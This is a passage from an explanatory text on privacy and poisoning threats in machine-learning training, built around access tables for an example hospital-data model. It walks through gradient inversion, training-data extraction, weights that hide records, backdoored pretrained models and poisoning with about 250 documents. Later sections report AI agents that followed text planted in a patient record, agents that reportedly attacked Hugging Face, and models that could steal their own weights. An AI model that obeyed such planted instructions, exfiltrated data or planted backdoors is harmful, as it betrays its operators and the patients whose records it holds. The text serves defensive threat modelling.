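| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
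| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone sensor readings) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The server could recover much more data if it also chose the weights it sent out. A malicious server recovered every HARUS record in batches of up to 512 by adjusting the biases so that a suitable number of records activated each row. It set the biases using one batch of similar data that did not come from the victim. Write access to the starting weights therefore increases what a party can read from the gradients.

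The attack recovered unusual records first. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 61 before it stalled, and most of these looked unlike the rest of the batch. If the same is true of medical records, patients with rare conditions face the greatest risk, and they may also be the easiest to identify.

These results are strong, but the setting is narrow because the attack needs a fully connected first layer and the gradient from a single training step. The abstract describes the network as "honestly trained", but the honest-but-curious tests used random initial weights, so they measure leakage only at the start of training.

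### Gradient inversion on realistic models

Most image models don't begin with a fully connected layer, so an attacker often has to search for the record. The attacker guesses the record, calculates the gradient it would have produced, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the observed one. *ARES* (2026) notes that this often works well only with small batches and fairly simple data, because the contributions of different records become mixed together.

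Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested the search method under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per batch and the correct label known. Of five modern image models trained on ImageNet, only Swin-T gave a reconstruction with recognisable structure. The method failed completely on three object detectors running in their normal training mode. Two versions of ResNet-18 with the same depth and width gave opposite results because their blocks applied the same operations in a different order. Valadi and colleagues conclude that this kind of reconstruction "appears improbable" for modern image models in their usual configurations.

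Their conclusion excludes malicious servers, attackers with a model of what the data usually looks like, and attacks that calculate the record directly, so it doesn't contradict the results from dividing gradients. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave to future work networks that begin with a convolutional layer, as most image models do. Together, the two papers suggest that the risk depends heavily on the model. A hospital that trains a small network on tables of measurements has less reason to assume its records are safe than one that trains a large image model.

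Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the providers' local model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project did not continue. The model used tables of patient data, so the findings on image models may not apply to it.

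Text gives an attacker a different advantage, because words come from a fixed vocabulary and the attacker can test candidates one by one. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) attacks language models with up to 8 billion weights in three stages. It uses the gradients of the model's first layer to shortlist words that could have been in the batch, assembles those words into candidate sentences, and then chooses the small set of sentences whose gradients best add up to the observed total. Li and Li report recovering meaningful text from batches as large as 128, although errors increased with batch size.

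*MineGrad* (2026) attacks models during LoRA fine-tuning, in which developers train a small set of added weights and leave the rest unchanged. The gradient for a batch reveals the average of the numerical codes for the words at a given position. The attacker then searches the vocabulary for the words whose codes are most similar to that average.

A larger batch is not a dependable defence in these cases. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) points out that when a batch has far fewer records than the model has categories, a single record dominates the gradient for most categories. Hiding the batch size may not help much either. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) found that an attacker who moderately overestimated the batch size generally got reconstructions at least as good as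 with the correct size.

How much a server can read from an update also depends on how many training steps the update covers. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) explains that some federated systems send the gradient of one batch, while others train for many steps and send only the overall change. In the second case, the server sees the model before and after training, but none of the steps between. Secure aggregation also limits what the server can read, because it shows the server only the sum of many parties' updates.

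Gradients from individual batches can reveal records, so the safest access-table entry for a party that sees them is partial read access to those records, unless someone has tested the actual model and batch size. Activations can also reveal records, which matters when several organisations each run part of a model.

### Extracting training data from a finished model

A party that never sees a gradient may still have access to the weights, which are the sum of all the training steps. The weights can encode specific training records (memorisation), and the party may be able to get the model to reproduce them (extraction). The standard test for a language model is to give it the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage from a known training text and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

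*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether query access alone could yield whole books. The researchers gave four commercial models the opening of a book and an instruction to continue it word for word, then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only long passages that matched the original almost exactly. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, complied with the plain request and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

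These figures are not typical, since most of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments recovered 10% or less. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books and chose most of them because another model had already memorised them. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The experiments also started with the book's opening lines, whereas an attacker looking for unknown records would have no such starting point.

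A famous novel probably appears many times in a collection of web text, in full and in quotations, whereas a patient's record may appear only once in M's data. The book experiments show that query access can amount to read access for some training data, but M can't use them to estimate the risk to a particular patient's record. That risk also depends on the form of the model's output. A language model fine-tuned on clinical notes could repeat a sentence from one of them, while a model that answers only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" could reveal far less of a record.

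Membership inference is a more modest attack that only determines whether a known record was in the training data. That can still be harmful. If everyone in the dataset had been treated for HIV, confirming that a person's record was there would reveal their diagnosis.

### Training code that hides records in the model

A party that writes the training code can make the model memorise data deliberately. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) studies a supplier whose code trains a model on someone else's private data. The supplier cannot watch the training, and the code cannot send anything over the network, so the data can only get out through the model itself. The data owner tests the finished model's accuracy and, if satisfied, either publishes the weights or lets people query the model.

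If the supplier can read the weights, the simplest method is to hide training data in their least important bits. A typical weight in these experiments had 32 bits, and changing the last 20 or so usually made almost no difference to accuracy. Song and colleagues trained a model normally, then compressed and encrypted some of the training data and wrote it into those bits. One text classifier had 2.6 million weights, and using 22 bits of each gave about 57 million bits of space. This was enough to store 70% of about 10,000 training documents, which the supplier could recover without error. The classifier's accuracy moved from 80.58% to 80.60%, so the owner would have seen nothing wrong when testing it.

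M could erase data stored this way by rounding every weight. Another of their methods would survive rounding because it stores information in the signs of the weights. The supplier adds a term to the loss that pushes each weight to be positive if it encodes a 1 and negative if it encodes a 0. In a model that classified faces by gender, the signs held 25 face images. The recovered pixels were off by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.01 percentage points.

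A supplier who can only query the model needs a different method. The code generates artificial images that look like noise, assigns them labels that encode the private data, and then trains the model on both these and the real images. Since the supplier knows how the code generates the artificial images, they can recreate them, submit them to the finished model, and decode the private data from the predicted labels.

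Song and colleagues applied this to the gender classifier, where each answer carries one bit. They reduced each face to 50 × 50 grey pixels with 4 bits per pixel, or 10,000 bits. With 170,000 artificial images, they recovered 17 recognisable faces, and accuracy fell only from 97.44% to 96.94%.

The artificial images outnumbered the 57,000 real ones by about three to one, so an owner who monitored the amount of data entering training might notice them, but one who tested only accuracy almost certainly would not. Generating extra images is also normal in training, since developers often add flipped or distorted copies to make a model more reliable. Song and colleagues note that many owners lack the expertise to audit training code, and that an audit may be impossible if the supplier keeps the code secret.

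In 2017, they knew of no leaks of specific records from conventionally trained deep networks. The book experiments show that some models now leak without any malicious code. Users of these models can extract only what the model happens to have memorised, whereas a malicious supplier can choose what the model stores.

### Corrupted pretrained models

A supplier can also capture records without writing any training code. Many developers download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed that whoever publishes the model can alter its weights so that fine-tuning stores some of the developer's records in those weights.

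The method uses the same division as gradient inversion. During training, the code moves each weight against its gradient, so the change in the weights carries the same information as the gradient. With a step size of 0.05, the patient (54, 120) from the earlier example would change the row's weights by −0.27 and −0.6 and the bias by −0.005. An attacker who knows the original weights and bias can subtract them from the final ones, then divide each weight's change by the bias's change: −0.27 / −0.005 = 54 and −0.6 / −0.005 = 120.

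Later training steps would normally obscure this change with thousands of others. Feng and Tramèr prevented that with a "data trap". They set a row's weights so that very few records would activate it, and connected it to the output so strongly that the first record to do so would usually cause a large error. The resulting update pushes the row's output so far below zero that no later record can activate it, so the row keeps the first record until the end of training.

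The traps sometimes failed. If the model classified the captured record correctly, the trap stayed open and later records usually spoiled it. If two records in a batch activated the same trap, the attacker recovered a mixture. Still, in a small image classifier with 64 traps, most of the recovered images were almost indistinguishable from the originals. The attack also recovered images from ViT and sentences from BERT, two widely used pretrained models, after fine-tuning on small public datasets, though the traps reduced these larger models' accuracy somewhat. Feng and Tramèr tested only fine-tuning that updates every weight, so their results don't cover LoRA.

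In most of these experiments, the attacker could read the fine-tuned weights. For a small model, an attacker with only query access could also recover a training image, using fewer than 10,000 queries to work out the trap's weights. Attackers use similar techniques to steal models by querying them.

Another paper whose title begins *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) shows how an attacker can alter pretrained models to make membership inference more accurate. It suggests that publishers provide checksums, short codes calculated from a file, so that developers can detect altered copies. A checksum would reveal that a third party had changed a model before uploading it again, but would not reveal traps that the publisher planted in the original.

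The rules of indirect access should therefore group write access to the starting weights with write access to the training code. If M starts from a downloaded model, its access table should include the publisher as a party, even if the publisher never communicates with M.

### What a code supplier ends up able to read

The rules are most useful when an analyst applies them repeatedly, because access gained through one rule can satisfy the conditions of another. Suppose M buys its training code from supplier S. M runs the code on its own isolated machines and later lets S query the finished model, like any other customer. S has no direct access to the patient records.

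1. The code sets the weights, and S wrote the code, so S can indirectly write the weights.
2. The code reads all 30,000 patient records during training and can store some of them in the weights. S can query the model, so S can partly read the records.
3. The code also handles the gradients and can add or alter records before using them. S therefore gains partial read access to the gradients and write access to M's working copy of the dataset.
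4. The weights determine the predictions, so S can influence the diagnoses that doctors receive.

Another pass through the rules adds nothing important, so the analyst can stop and compare the two rows.

| Supplier S | Training records | Training code | Intermediate values | Final weights | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | none | read, write | none | query | read (own) |
| After applying the rules | partial read, write | read, write | partial read, write | partial read, write, query | read (own), partial write |

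Partial recovery can still expose many patients. An age below 128 takes 7 bits and a blood pressure below 256 takes 8, so S needs 15 bits to encode both for each patient. If M's model gives one of two answers, each query yields one bit. The gender classifier tolerated about three artificial inputs for each real one. At the same ratio, S could add 90,000 artificial inputs to M's 30,000 records and recover 90,000 / 15 = 6,000 patients, a fifth of the dataset. The actual number would depend on how well M's model memorised the artificial inputs.

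Isolating the training machines doesn't prevent any of this, since Song and colleagues assumed the machines were isolated. Closing S's account wouldn't stop the attack if a colluding doctor at hospital A submitted S's queries, or if M sold access to the public and S opened another account. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would make the attack take 90 days. M would do better to have someone independent read the code, or to write the code itself.

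### Differential privacy

Indirect reading depends on individual records leaving a trace in the weights. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much of a trace any one record can leave. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistics in general. In the example of the clerk who compared two wage bills, if the company added a suitable random amount to each total before publishing it, the clerk could no longer tell how much of the difference was the new colleague's salary.

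To define it for machine learning, let *T* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by a single record. *T* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *O* of possible trained models,

Pr[*T*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*T*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ

Adding or removing one patient can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient is in the dataset, seeing the weights could raise that to at most 73% when ε is 1 and 99.97% when ε is 8, ignoring δ.

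The limit applies to the weights and to anything someone calculates from them without going back to the records. It therefore covers reading the weights file, querying the model and extraction, whatever method the attacker uses.

The usual way to achieve differential privacy is DP-SGD, which Feng and Tramèr describe as two changes to each training step. The training code first clips each record's gradient, scaling it down if its length exceeds a fixed maximum. It then adds random noise to the gradient of the batch. The patient (54, 120) shows why clipping alone is not enough. The gradient (5.4, 12, 0.1) has a length of about 13.16. Clipping it to a length of 1 gives roughly (0.410, 0.912, 0.0076), but dividing the first two numbers by the third still gives 54 and 120. If the code then adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number, the noise will typically be around a hundred times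 larger than the third number, and the division will no longer recover the patient's values.

Noise also makes the model less accurate, so developers often choose a large ε and hope that real attacks will reveal less than the theory allows. The theory assumes an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, while most attackers see only the finished model. Feng and Tramèr showed that an attacker who corrupts the pretrained model can learn nearly as much as the theory permits about whether a chosen record was in the fine-tuning data, with only query access to the finished model. They altered a model so that the chosen record would strongly activate a unit that no other record activated, and almost all of the record's clipped gradient went to that unit's weights. The attacker then compared the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. They concluded that values of ε above 8, which at least one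 production system has used, are unsafe if the developer doesn't trust the source of the pretrained model.

Even a small ε leaves several kinds of access open. Differential privacy protects one record at a time, so if a patient has ten scans in the dataset, the bound for all ten together is the weaker 10ε. It also allows the model to reveal facts about groups. If hospital B had an outbreak of a drug-resistant infection, M's model could reveal the outbreak without revealing much about any one patient.

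Differential privacy also does little against poisoning by a large supplier of data. It limits how much one altered record can change the weights, but hospital A supplies 10,000 records and could alter many of them.

Differential privacy also doesn't restrict anyone who handles the data before the code adds the noise. M still reads all 30,000 records, and a server that receives unprotected gradients can still divide them. The guarantee also depends on the training code doing what its author claims. If supplier S sold M a program labelled "differentially private" that left out the noise, the program would run normally and might produce a more accurate model.

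## Training by one organisation

When company M trains alone, it uses what Marchal and colleagues call centralised training. The data sources, the storage platform and the training platform have access to training data, and only the central server has the model. M's first access table follows this pattern.

The storage and training platforms usually belong to the same organisation and may be a single machine. Marchal and colleagues conclude that the data sources must fully trust this central server, because an attacker who took it over would get all the sensitive records at once. Hospital A will find it hard to judge whether M's server can be trusted, because that depends on which people and programs have accounts on it. The table includes all these people and programs in M's row.

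### The parties inside company M

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists eight roles in a machine learning operation: business stakeholder, solution architect, data scientist, data engineer, software engineer, and three kinds of operations engineer. It describes each role's responsibilities and the security knowledge the role requires, but not what each role can read or change. M would have to work that out, and add outside firms and AI agents to the list.

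Suppose M employs a data engineer who runs the storage platform, a researcher who writes the training code, and an administrator who manages all the servers. It pays a labelling firm to mark which scans show pneumonia, and it uses a free training library from an outside supplier. The researcher gives some programming tasks to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands. M's single row then becomes six, one for each of these parties.

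| Party | Training records | Training code | Intermediate values | Final weights | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | read, write (all 30,000) | none | none | none | none |
| Researcher | read (all 30,000) | read, write | read, write | read, write | read |
| Administrator | read, write (all 30,000) | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| Labelling firm | read (scans), write (labels) | none | none | none | none |
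| Library supplier | none | read, write (the library) | none | none | none |
| AI agent | read (all 30,000) | read, write | read, write | read, write | read |

The administrator can do everything that M can do. To decide whether to trust M, hospital A should ask how many people have the access listed in this row and who checks their work.

The agent has the same access as the researcher because it uses the researcher's account. The library supplier has little direct access, but its code runs during training with the researcher's permissions, so the supplier has indirect access to the records and the weights. The data engineer and the labelling firm can also influence the weights indirectly, through the records.

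M could remove some of this access without slowing anyone's work. The researcher needs the training program to read the records but rarely needs to open a patient's file, so M could give read permission to the program's account and not to the researcher's. The researcher could still write code that copies patient files elsewhere, so M would also need a second person to review code changes.

### Injecting records and altering them

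Marchal and colleagues describe two main ways to poison a centrally trained model. A malicious data source can inject harmful records that end up in the combined dataset. A malicious storage platform can modify the dataset after it has arrived. They rate modification as the bigger threat, because the attacker knows the whole dataset and can change any part of it.

Suppose hospital A relabels all its pneumonia scans as normal. If the three hospitals see similar patients, two thirds of the pneumonia scans still have the correct label, and M's model will probably still learn to recognise the disease, though less reliably. M's data engineer could relabel the pneumonia scans from all three hospitals, and the model would learn to classify pneumonia as normal.

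The data engineer can also hide the damage. M would usually notice it when testing the model on validation data, but the data engineer may control that data too. If the validation scans have the same false labels, the model will appear highly accurate. Hospital A cannot hide the damage this way unless M takes its validation data from A's records.

M could make changes to the records easier to detect by having each hospital calculate a checksum for the records it sends and give the checksum to someone at M other than the data engineer. If the stored records no longer match the checksum, someone has changed them since they arrived. M would have to keep an untouched copy of the records, because cleaning and labelling also change them. A checksum would not detect records that a hospital falsified before sending them.

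Marchal and colleagues also consider outsiders who change labels by giving feedback. They rate this a moderate threat, since such an attacker can alter only a few labels and does not know the rest of the dataset. In M's system, though, a doctor who uploads a scan and then corrects the diagnosis chooses both the input and the label. If M retrains on corrections, that doctor adds a complete record to the training data using only query access and a feedback button.

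### How many records an attacker needs

The ranking of these threats assumes that an attacker who controls less of the dataset can do less harm. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this assumption on language models. It studies backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an unrealistically large amount of text.

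Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They poisoned each of the eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 or 500 documents, and ran all 24 versions three times, for a total of 72 models.

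The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers made each poisoned document as follows.

1. They took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document.
2. They added the trigger phrase.
3. They added between 400 and 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary.

To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave each finished model 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is high when the words are hard to predict, as in gibberish. Text was noticeably worse once perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

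An experiment that used less compute gave a similar result for a different behaviour. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more examples when they were packed densely into the same batches. The researchers suspect that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data for the attack to work, but they did not test this.

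The pattern also held for fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The model behaved normally without the trigger or with a similar but incorrect one, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor.

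Clean data may fail to dilute a backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger. If hospital A mislabels ordinary pneumonia scans, the other hospitals' correct labels contradict it. But if A adds a small mark to 250 pneumonia scans and labels them normal, the model learns about the mark only from A, because no scan from B or C has it. Another likely factor, according to Souly and colleagues, is that larger models learn more from each example.

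Hospital A can write 10,000 records, so 250 would be 2.5% of its contribution. If M recruited 297 more hospitals of the same size, A's share of the dataset would fall from a third to a third of one percent, but A could still write 10,000 records. One employee at A with permission to enter scans might be able to supply 250. The access table should therefore give the number of records each party can write as well as its share.

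The number 250 itself shouldn't go into M's threat model, because it comes from language models that learned to produce gibberish, while M is training an image classifier on labelled scans. M would also go through its small dataset many times during training, so each falsified record would influence the model more than once.

The results also do not show how dangerous such backdoors would be in a finished language model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion weights or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

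Anthropic also argues that the findings help attackers less than they might seem to, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the dataset. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. The argument is reasonable for text from the open web, where a developer decides what to collect, but it doesn't apply to hospital A, since M has already agreed to take A's records.

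Marchal and colleagues' ranking is still partly correct. A malicious storage platform can do more harm than a malicious source, because it can ruin the whole model and falsify the test. But M would be wrong to assume that a source is harmless just because it supplies a small share of the data.

### Insiders

An insider is someone who uses legitimate access, or access kept after leaving a job, against the organisation. The best-known case in model training is disputed. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and then sued him. It alleged that he had tampered with the code of a model training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. TechNode (2024) reported that the claim was for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

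Rumours on social media alleged that the tampering had caused losses of up to $10 million (Fortune, 2024). According to 杨 (2026), ByteDance called the rumours seriously exaggerated and maintained that the tampering had affected only an internal research project. A court treated the matter as a breach of contract and ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages. ByteDance has appealed.

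In a podcast released in October 2026, the intern said he asked GPT to write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs. He said he ran it by hand about five times in roughly ten days, because the other intern had been stopping colleagues' programs. Former colleagues dispute this. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) describes a document in which they say the interference lasted four months and affected two projects, one of which used around a hundred processors.

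The dispute is mainly about interrupted training, so it concerns availability more than what a model learned, although Chinese headlines call the incident "poisoning". On either account, the intern could interfere with other people's jobs. M could prevent that by letting each researcher stop or change only their own jobs. A log that researchers cannot edit would also help settle whether the interference lasted ten days or four months.

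星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes how an engineer at another Beijing company did more damage with a login that should no longer have worked.

1. In July and August 2024, the engineer's department told its staff three times to move their files from one group of servers to another, and said that the department would lose its right to use the old servers. The engineer acknowledged the message.
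2. On 3 September, he logged in to the old servers with his existing password and found that his department's files had gone.
3. He tried to list the files of the company's AI games department, which used the same servers. When the system did not respond in time, he ordered it to delete everything in the directory, using the highest administrator privileges, and went home.
4. Maintenance staff noticed and stopped the deletion 17 hours later. By then the company had lost 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models for generating 3D objects and video.

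Prosecutors concluded that he wanted space to run a model for an acquaintance outside the company. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal. A table of permissions would have listed him as having no access to the old servers after August, so it would have missed that he could delete another department's work. A table of what each party could actually do would have included this.

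Insiders can also copy files without damaging anything. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that a Google engineer moved more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account over about a year. The files allegedly described the hardware and software of data centres that train large models. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge overturned the espionage conviction for lack of evidence and sentenced him to just under a year in prison. M's access table has no column for descriptions of this kind. A developer whose advantage lies in how it trains models, rather than in any one model, should add one.

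### Data and labelling suppliers

The labelling firm in the hospital example can label all 30,000 scans, so it has wider influence than any one hospital. It cannot add a mark to the scans, but it could use a feature that some of them already have. If one make of scanner prints a logo in the corner, the firm could label every scan that has the logo as normal, and the model might learn to miss pneumonia on scans from those machines.

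M could send a random sample of scans to a second firm to relabel. If the first firm had falsified 250 labels and M rechecked 5% of the dataset, about a dozen of the falsely labelled scans would be in the sample. But honest labellers also disagree. If they disagreed on 5% of scans, the 1,500 rechecked scans would include about 75 honest disagreements. M would be more likely to notice the attack if it looked for disagreements that share a feature, such as the logo.

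Suppliers also hold information that their customers want to keep secret. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI developers. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had confirmed a security breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so an intruder could have learned about several competing developers.

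Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people, and lists training methods among the exposed material. A developer has to tell a supplier of expert data which tasks to write and how to judge the answers, and those instructions can reveal what the developer is trying to teach its models.

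These reports concern exposure, or read access. A developer in this position should also find out whether the intruder could have changed data before delivery. This question is more pressing because, in the fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data, but add that the feasibility of this has been studied less than that of poisoning web text.

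### Compromised libraries and clusters

The attackers reached Mercor through a malicious update to LiteLLM, an open-source library. Mercor's customers could have been affected even if they had checked their own software carefully, because the library was running at Mercor. An access table that includes a labelling firm should therefore note that the firm's software suppliers may be able to reach whatever the firm can.

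A corrupted training library within the developer's own systems is hard to detect from the model it produces. Marchal and colleagues explain that most training involves some randomness, so M has no single correct set of weights to check the result against. The library could add a backdoor without changing the stored dataset, or hide training records in the model.

The damage a corrupted serialisation library can do depends on where it runs. At hospital A, it could alter A's 10,000 records as it packages them. On M's storage platform, it could alter all 30,000. Data cleaning might catch some of the changes in both cases. If the training platform used the library to package the finished weights, it could alter the model after training, when data cleaning would no longer help. M should therefore test the file it deploys as well as the model in the training platform's memory.

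Attackers have also broken into training clusters, groups of machines that work together. Ray is an open-source program for running AI jobs on such clusters. In 2024, the security company Oligo reported a campaign it named ShadowRay against Ray clusters that their owners had left reachable from the internet. Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not require a login, so anyone who could connect to it could run commands on the cluster. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and collected passwords, but the same access would have let them copy or alter models.

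Ray's developers replied that they had designed it for use inside a trusted network. In the data flow diagram's terms, they assumed that everyone inside the boundary could be trusted, and the owners put the boundary in the wrong place. M could rely less on that boundary by requiring every user and program to log in to the cluster, even from within the company.

### Restricting access to the weights

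Weights are unusually convenient to steal because one file contains the result of all the data collection and training. In 2024, the research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professionals who take easy opportunities |
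| 3 | criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND recommended that developers keep all copies of a model's weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people who can access the weights. In an access table, that means changing "read" to "query" for as many parties as possible, since most researchers who want to study a model's answers don't need a copy of the weights.

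Developers have since adopted some of these controls. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter protections for its most capable models at the time. One of them requires a second person to approve access to the weights, so a single dishonest employee or stolen password is no longer enough to gain access. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

A limit on copying speed protects large models better than small ones. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. If M's diagnostic model has 100 million weights of four bytes each, the file is 400 megabytes and could be copied in less than seven minutes, so M would have to rely on limiting who can open it. A speed limit would also do little to stop someone from copying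 a few hundred documents over a year.

Anthropic's policy at that time did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. They are the hardest people to defend against, but they also have the most access, so an outsider who relied on the policy needed to know about the exclusion. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and based the new version on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

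The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) starts with the attackers, as RAND did. Developers who sign its chapter on safety and security agree to state which attackers their measures should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. For models whose weights are not public, the measures include encryption, restricted access and background checks on people who could read or change the weights. The commitments apply only to the most capable general-purpose models, so a company like M would not have to meet them for a small diagnostic model.

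Under the code, theft or sabotage by the models themselves also counts as an insider threat. A developer that follows it therefore has to treat its own AI systems as parties in its threat model as well as assets to protect.

### AI agents that write code

Developers now use AI agents for much of their programming. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and covers all merged code, not just training code, but it shows that an access table for such a developer needs a row for agents.

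The percentage measures authorship, not access. An agent that needs a person's approval to merge its changes has less power than one that can merge them itself, even if both write the same code. The value of approval depends on how carefully people read the changes. If M's agent writes five times as much code as the researcher did, and the researcher spends no more time on reviews, each line gets a fifth of the attention.

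An agent can cause harm without an attacker, by misunderstanding a task or pursuing it in a way nobody intended. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Agents also create a new kind of indirect access. A language model reads instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a sentence in a file can change what the agent does. Suppose the comments field of a patient record from hospital A contains an instruction to send the dataset to an outside address. A researcher would ignore it, but an agent that opens the record to fix a formatting error might follow it. If it did, hospital A would have used its write access to one record to read all 30,000. Anyone who can write documentation, error messages or library code that the agent reads could do the same.

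M can limit this by giving the agent its own account instead of the researcher's. For most programming tasks, the agent could work on a copy of the code with a few hundred invented patient records and no internet connection.

| AI agent | Training records | Training code | Intermediate values | Final weights | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the researcher's account | read (all 30,000) | read, write | read, write | read, write | read |
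| Using its own account | none | read, write (a copy) | none | none | none |

With a separate account, M's logs also record the agent's actions separately from the researcher's. The agent could still put harmful code into the copy, and that code would have access to the real records once someone merged and ran it. Someone other than the person who assigned the task should therefore review any change to the code that handles records or saves weights.

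## Training on someone else's hardware

Company M may not own enough processors to train its diagnostic model. It could rent machines from cloud provider P and run its own training code on them. It could also send P the patient records and a description of the model, and have P train the model and return a file of weights. P handles the records either way, but M can check much less of the work if P does the training.

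### Renting machines and handing over the job

When M rents machines, its researcher writes the training code, starts the job and monitors the loss. P supplies the processors, the storage and the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer among several customers. If M hands the training job over to P, P also chooses the code, the settings and the random numbers.

The access table also needs rows for P's platform administrator, who manages the hypervisor, and H, the company that designs the processors. *SoK: A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) lists the hardware manufacturer as a party because it could build a hidden flaw into a chip. It also ranks attackers by their access to the machine, from remote users, the weakest, through administrators to people who can physically touch the hardware, the strongest.

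| Party | Training records | Training code | Intermediate values | Final weights | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company M, renting machines | read, write (all 30,000) | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| Company M, handing over the job | read, write (all 30,000) | none | none | read, write | read, write |
| Cloud provider P, either way | read, write (all 30,000) | read, write | read, write | read, write | none |
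| P's administrator, either way | read, write (all 30,000) | read, write | read, write | read, write | none |
| Hardware maker H | none | none | none | none | none |

P has no access to predictions because M deploys the finished model on its own servers. The rest of P's row is the same in both arrangements. Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021) write in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* that the owner of a computing platform has full control over the device. The arrangements differ in what P has permission to do and in what M can see. If M rents machines, P would have to tamper with M's job to change the weights. If P runs the job, M pays P to set the weights and has no code or training log to check them against.

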